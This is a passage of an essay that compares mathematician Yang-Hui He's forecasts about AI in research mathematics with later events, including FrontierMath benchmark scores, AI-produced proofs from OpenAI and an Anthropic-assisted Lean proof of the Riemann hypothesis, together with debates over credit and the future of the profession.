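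In mid-May 2025, He was one of thirty experts whom Epoch invited to Berkeley to write Tier 4 problems, which were meant to take leading academics weeks or months to solve. The Financial Times' *Can ChatGPT win a Fields Medal?* (2025) reports that everyone signed a confidentiality agreement. The experts were trying to write problems that o4-mini, an OpenAI model, could not solve. He wrote one and earned $1,500.

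He was impressed nonetheless, and told the Financial Times of "a general feeling of awe". In 2022, he said, ChatGPT could not find the tenth digit of seven divided by 13. Now the model solved some of the new problems in minutes. He was most struck by its literature search, which found obscure but relevant papers. In his November 2025 essay, he wrote that the group agreed it often felt like talking to an experienced colleague.

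The scores He quotes are much lower than that description might suggest. His slides give 2% on advanced problems in December 2024, 10–25% on Tiers 1 to 3 in March 2025, and 10% on Tier 4 in October 2025. The essay gives 10–30% without specifying the tier. He told Scientific American that the AI solved about 10% of the Berkeley problems within a month, which is hard to reconcile with the October date on the slides.

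Tier 4 scores have risen steeply since then:

| Model | Score on Tier 4 | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | Original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| GPT-5.5 | about 75% | Corrected |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88% | Corrected |

The first score, six of the 48 private problems, comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The last two come from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Part of the jump between the versions may be due to changes in the test. In June 2026 Epoch fixed errors in 42% of all the problems, and its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records that it corrected 12 in Tier 4 and threw out seven. The models had therefore lost points on some faulty questions in the original version.

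Another reason for caution is that OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions. But Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those problems and 55% of the ones OpenAI had never seen. The samples are small, but one would expect the opposite if the model had trained on the answers.

He expected a fifth tier of open problems, and wrote in November 2025 that "the frightening thing" was how close AI was to it. Epoch has since published a set of open problems. According to AI Paper Delta's *Epoch confirms GPT5.4 Pro solved a frontier math open problem*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved one of them, and the mathematician who had contributed it confirmed the solution.

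### The library was supposed to come first

In May 2024 He thought a "linguistic database" of all contemporary mathematics was "certainly many decades in the future". Once it existed, he expected a system like AlphaGeometry to produce new mathematics from it. He put the incomplete Lean library first among his reasons for thinking that automated discovery was far off.

Eighteen months later, He thought it conceivable that software would translate every journal paper into Lean in the "not too distant future". After that, he wrote, using reinforcement learning to find proofs of major open problems "might no longer be a fantasy". In the same essay, he described language models as having been trained on essentially all of the mathematical literature. So one kind of linguistic database already existed, though in 2024 he may have meant a formal one.

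Both forecasts assume that mathematicians will first complete the library and that machines will then find the great proofs. By the time of the essay, language models were already helping with proofs without the library. In October 2025 Ernest Ryu of UCLA asked ChatGPT about a method that Yurii Nesterov had proposed in 1983 for finding the lowest point of a function. Nobody had proved that the method always settles at the minimum. ChatGPT kept producing wrong proofs with useful steps in them. Ryu checked them by hand, a job Lean does for AlphaProof, and fed the good steps back. Ryu had a simplified case after about 12 hours of work and the full proof a few days later.

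He made his boldest forecast in the interview that Scientific American published in August 2026. He said the question now was whether AI could help to solve truly important open problems, and that it was "only a matter of time". He probably said this well before August, because the interview first appeared in German and he refers in it to the "past eight years" of work that began in 2017. By June 2026 he had already put his name to the *Nature* comment, which mentions what was "perhaps the first major mathematical result produced by a machine".

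That result was OpenAI's answer to the unit-distance problem, announced on 20 May. The problem is to find how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that, for any positive ε, this number stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. An internal OpenAI model found arrangements that exceed this limit. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* attributes the result's importance to the problem's mathematical depth as well as its simplicity. The mathematician Will Sawin received the proof on a weekend and by Monday had decided to write a paper improving on it, according to Gizmodo's *An OpenAI Model ‘Disproved’ a Famous Math Conjecture*. People had surpassed DeepMind's matrix algorithm just as quickly, yet He and his co-authors call the unit-distance result major.

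On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to a Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that some 10,000 AI agents, directed by OpenAI's mathematicians, found that a smooth flow can break down, with speeds becoming infinite. Their solution allows an outside force to act on the fluid. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that there were rumours about where the proof came from and that OpenAI denied all the allegations.

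So the "matter of time" was very short, and the machines did more than help. But the formal library that He expected to come first is still incomplete. Burtsev and colleagues wrote in June that formalisation needs human input and that full automation is a long-term goal. Lean is already useful for checking particular proofs, such as AlphaProof's Olympiad solutions, even though nobody can yet translate the whole literature into it.

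### How much of the October release was new?

On 6 October OpenAI released more than 700 papers on over 300 problems. Yu Deng, a Fields medallist at the University of Chicago, read several of them and gave his opinion in a talk later that month, published in Chinese as 邓 (2026), *菲尔兹奖得主邓煜谈AI数学证明*. He considers a good share of the results very major advances. He thinks most of them rest on what people already understood about the problems and on techniques people had developed. The AI either combined techniques from different fields or extended existing ideas into new ones.

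Deng says some of the papers simply follow a human line of thought, often without acknowledging it. More than one mathematician described giving a model their ideas and finding a nearly identical proof in the release a few weeks later. This is more serious than the usual reliance on earlier work, because the new idea may belong to a living person who got no credit. But Deng's "most" is an expert's impression from a small sample, and nobody has yet traced the ideas paper by paper.

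Peter Sarnak of Princeton made a similar point about the Riemann hypothesis in November, telling Xinhua that the machines used tools people had developed (*Acclaimed mathematician stresses human understanding of math in AI era*, 2026). Both remarks are consistent with what He and his co-authors wrote in June, that no AI system had yet invented a radically new concept. But Deng credits the AI with new techniques, and a technique that makes progress possible on an old problem can be very valuable without being a new concept.

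Deng also criticises OpenAI for releasing the papers without a formal check, since more than one contained errors and some were later withdrawn. He would like to see the models' reasoning, because mathematicians who prove something important normally explain how they thought of it. OpenAI published that reasoning for very few of the proofs.

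## Does he think AI will replace mathematicians, and what would be left for them?

Yang-Hui He does not expect AI to replace mathematicians in the near future. He predicts a partnership, because AI still lacks abilities that research needs. He accepts that AI might one day do all of mathematics, finding the problems as well as the proofs, but he thinks mathematicians would still be valuable for understanding the results and explaining them to everyone else. In September 2025 his example of that "distant future" was an automatically generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Fourteen months later a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model.

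### Partners now, priests later

In May 2024 He wrote that the theorist was "in no way in danger" of replacement by AI in the near future. A policy maker at an AI safety conference had joked to him that mathematicians were high on the list of jobs to go. He thought she was thinking only of the bottom-up side of the job. But the top-down side depends heavily on spotting patterns, and he thinks AI is better than people at that. That leaves people a narrower advantage, in knowing which patterns are worth pursuing.

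A year later he was still predicting a combination of human expertise and AI. In *How Did Geometry Create Modern Physics?*, a Quanta Magazine podcast from May 2025, he passed on an answer from Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem. Wiles told him that calculators have made arithmetic by hand pointless, yet we still teach it to small children because it shapes their minds. This is a good reason to teach mathematics, but it doesn't show that anyone would keep paying for research. After the weekend in Berkeley that month, He told the Financial Times that he wasn't saying the experts had felt "existentially threatened".

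By September 2025 he sounded less comfortable. In *Are we heading for a future of superintelligent AI mathematicians?*, Harris (2025) describes him on a panel at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, marvelling that generative AI did mathematics so well without understanding any of it. "Where is our place?" he asked. In the same discussion he said that he really wanted to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and that he would accept mathematicians having to "become priests to oracles" to get one. Musser, in *When AI Can Do It All, What Will Be Left*, quotes him as happy to receive the proof from God, an oracle or the mind of Terence Tao. Since he voiced both unease and enthusiasm in the same discussion, they should not be read as a change of mind.

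His later statements are calmer. In an October letter to The Sunday Times, *AI and the power of human imagination*, He (2025) agreed with a columnist that AI would drive science, not threaten it. He also asked the government and private donors to fund AI-assisted research, the kind his institute does. In June 2026, Burtsev and colleagues wrote in *Nature* that AI was augmenting human creativity without displacing it, much as the telescope extended our sight. He and his co-authors, one of whom works at Google DeepMind, declared competing interests.

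In the interview *Scientific American* published in August 2026, he said that the prospect of a mathematical breakthrough by AI worried him "not at all". He said he just wanted to know the answers and didn't need to prove the theorems himself. This remark may predate the *Nature* comment, since the German original of the interview came out earlier, though the exact date is unclear.

### What full automation would take

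In his essay of November 2025, He divides full automation into three parts. AI would have to:

- find new problems in Platonic data and in the existing literature;
- find proofs that a computer can check, using a vastly larger Mathlib;
- judge how much a result matters, in its global and historical context.

He thought then that mathematics was "still quite far" from this. The list is useful because AI could achieve its parts at different times. AI could become excellent at proofs while remaining poor at choosing problems, and that alone would change the profession, since mathematicians have largely earned their reputations by proving things.

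In their *Nature* comment, Burtsev and colleagues argue that choosing problems and judging results will stay human for now, because both depend on taste, the sense of which questions are worth asking and which results matter. They say that questions come either from outside a field, through practical problems and neighbouring disciplines, or from a theory's own logic and standards of beauty. Einstein arrived at special relativity after noticing that classical mechanics and Maxwell's equations treated light in contradictory ways. He had to know both theories and see that the contradiction was important. They argue that today's AI systems have only limited access to this kind of context. AI can produce many conjectures, but most are trivial, already known or false, and experts still have to pick out the good ones.

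They add that the deepest advances often need radically new concepts of a kind AI had yet to invent. Such concepts can be useful before they are rigorously defined, as calculus was. Richard Feynman's path integral describes a quantum system by combining all the ways something could happen. Nobody has fully defined it rigorously, yet it has given mathematicians new ways to tell knots apart.

Yang-Hui He's best example is again Gauss. In the podcast, he was struck that Gauss thought of defining π(x) at all. Primes are separate whole numbers, so it was an odd idea to treat their count as something like a smooth curve. Today any curve-fitting program could get close to x/ln x from Gauss's table, but somebody first had to decide to plot π(x).

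The argument from context is weaker than it looks, because limited access is the sort of problem engineers fix. The *Nature* comment suggests they could do so by having AI rank open problems using criteria that researchers choose, map the literature to find gaps and unexpected parallels, and then propose conjectures to fill the gaps. If that worked, researchers would need taste only to choose the criteria.

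Sanjeev Arora, a Princeton computer scientist who sat on the Heidelberg panel with him, expects something like this. According to the Heidelberg Laureate Forum blog, Arora said his guess was that AI would be good at making conjectures, "and that's the creative part". His reason was that, over the previous ten years, the things people thought hard for AI had often turned out to be easy, and vice versa. This is a good reason to distrust any list of abilities that are safe from AI, but it is hardly evidence about conjectures in particular.

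### Shakespeare, Bach and chess

He told the panel that he had asked a colleague in an English department what mathematicians would do if AI managed all three parts. The colleague replied that English professors write commentary on Shakespeare and still find it very interesting. Mathematicians could likewise digest a machine's proof, make sense of it and talk about it. In the essay, He adds the example of philosophers who have spent centuries on Plato, and imagines mathematics departments full of experts digesting proofs that AI has produced and Lean has checked. In the Scientific American interview, he used music as the comparison instead. He didn't compose Bach's works, but he can listen to them all day and be deeply moved.

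The comparison with Bach is a good answer to the fear that mathematics would stop being enjoyable, but a poor one to the fear of losing a job, since people enjoy listening to Bach without being paid for it. Arora's comparison with chess has a similar limit. Chess is more popular than ever, although machines have been much better at it than people for 25 years. But professional chess players can earn a living from an audience, and few people would pay to watch a mathematician prove a lemma.

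The comparison with Shakespeare comes closest to describing a profession. Shakespeare wrote for a paying crowd, but a machine's proof may be unreadable until someone rewrites it, so the commentator is more necessary, at least at first. The work might also be temporary, because a proof, unlike *Hamlet*, could one day have an explanation that satisfies everybody. However, mathematicians have published more than 200 proofs of the law of quadratic reciprocity, so one explanation may not be enough for them.

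Maia Fraser, a mathematician at the University of Ottawa, objected on the same panel to the way the others talked about the future. She argued that AI will leave people out of the loop only if they choose to take themselves out of it. She advised young researchers to work out what they value in being a mathematician and to protect it. According to Musser, Fraser also worries that society's willingness to pay for mathematics is already weak and may not survive automation. Yang-Hui He's comparison with English departments doesn't address this worry, because those departments need public support too.

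### A proof in 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis limits how far the primes can stray from their expected frequency. Bernhard Riemann stated it in 1859 as a claim about the zeros of the zeta function, the points where that function equals zero. All of them, apart from some well-understood ones, should lie on a single line. An equivalent statement uses li(x), the refined version of Gauss's estimate for the number of primes up to x:

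|π(x) − li(x)| < √x ln x / 8π

for every x from 2,657 upwards. Up to a million, for example, li(x) is too high by about 130, and the limit is about 550.

In August 2026 an unreleased version of Claude tried to prove the hypothesis and failed. It did raise the proven minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%, as Anthropic announced. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* described the hypothesis as "no closer to being solved". On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis and a generalised version of it.

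Alpöge describes the work as shared until near the end. He says he had them combine two quite different ideas in a simplified setting, then guided them to the corresponding situation in the real problem. From there, he says, Claude far outpaced him. The argument moved into automorphic forms on larger groups, an area in which he admits to having little mastery. The earliest step in his timeline dates from 6 October, about six weeks before the announcement.

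He gives one example of what amazed him. The proof derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov used on a version of the hypothesis for clock arithmetic, where the aim is to limit the number of solutions of an equation. You build a function of degree D that is zero at every solution, and so flat there that each zero counts m times. The function can have at most D zeros, counted this way, so there are at most D/m solutions. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this flatness, because you cannot differentiate them. Using ideas from the simplified setting, Alpöge and Claude imitated it with a chain of theta lifts, operations that carry a highly symmetric function from one setting to another. Claude suggested that the chain should have about √X links for a sum over the numbers up to X.

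Alpöge released the proof only in Lean, as about 17 million lines of code. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. A version in ordinary text ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge decided that nobody would want it.

The checking took a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies the proof on four grounds. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that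 a separate check at the University of Waterloo covered 1,484,729 definitions and theorems and showed that the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

A 940-page human proof of the generalised hypothesis appeared on the same day, reportedly after 12 years' work without AI. Within about eight hours, readers using AI models had reported doubtful steps in it, according to *数学进入了一个新纪元* (龙, 2026).

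### Who explains the oracle?

He does not seem to have commented publicly on the Alpöge proof, so any comparison with his forecasts comes from others. His "distant future" came very quickly, though the proof was not automatic in the sense he meant, since Alpöge chose the problem and steered the early work. The priests in his forecast have also appeared. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes how hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne talk about the proof.

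Mathematicians have plenty to do. Alpöge says he presented a complete argument before mastering the mathematics around it, and that he has taken only a step. The Chinese newspaper Global Times reported that Brian Conrad of Stanford called it absurd to publish a proof that its author did not fully understand. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide in the style of ordinary number theory. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, but reduces that inequality to thirteen statements that it does not yet prove in readable form.

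But Rubinstein wrote this guide with Claude, Codex and Gemini. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, expects AI to compress the material further before mathematicians try to grasp the whole. So AI is already doing much of the priests' work, which Yang-Hui He had reserved for people. He told Scientific American that humans would remain indispensable for interpretation, context and evaluation, but interpretation now looks more like another task that people share with AI.

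A better reason to think that people will keep doing mathematics is that nobody else can understand a theorem for them, even if someone else proves it. Janna Levin, a co-host of the Quanta Magazine podcast, said that if a superintelligence solved quantum gravity, she would still have to understand it herself. People may therefore stay curious about mathematics, though that doesn't necessarily mean mathematics departments will survive.

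### Was Claude's part a decisive leap?

In June, Burtsev and colleagues wrote that people still made the decisive creative leaps "for now". Several mathematicians defended a similar view the day after Alpöge's announcement. Shing-Tung Yau, a Fields medallist, made much the same point as Sarnak, telling reporters that the AI had only combined existing methods, according to China Science Daily. Maynard compared Claude to a runner who covers the last short stretch of a long race. Xu Wenqiang of Tsinghua University said that AI had not yet had an idea as original as Riemann's use of complex analysis to study primes.

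They may be right that the proof contains no radically new concept, but they were judging an argument that nobody had yet read in full. The Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to explanations of "the new ideas in this proof". As with the October papers, an advance can also be decisive without a new concept. Stepanov's method had existed for more than fifty years without anyone finding a way to adapt it to the whole numbers. If Alpöge's account is accurate, Claude made some of the steps that finally did so, which is more than completing the final stage.

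The division of credit rests largely on the word of one man, who works for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The company had listed on the Nasdaq the day before. Alpöge calls the timing horrible and says the cynical explanation is false.

The proof tests only the second item on He's list, finding proofs. It doesn't support Arora's guess about conjectures, because the conjecture was Riemann's and Alpöge had been planning to work on it since he was a student. Yau thinks AI can't pose central questions, which is a stronger claim than He and his co-authors made in June.

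Fraser is right that people chose, but uncomfortably few of them did. Alpöge consulted Anthropic's leadership and a few mathematicians he trusted, then decided to publish before he understood the proof. Everyone else found out the day he published. Yau complained that a handful of American companies control the most powerful systems and that some restrict access for Chinese researchers. The profession can still decide what to reward. Xu expects it to give less weight to being first with a proof and more to explaining machine proofs and asking good questions. Maynard told the same reporters that nobody has yet settled how to publish such results or how to assess young mathematicians, who have the most to lose from the uncertainty.
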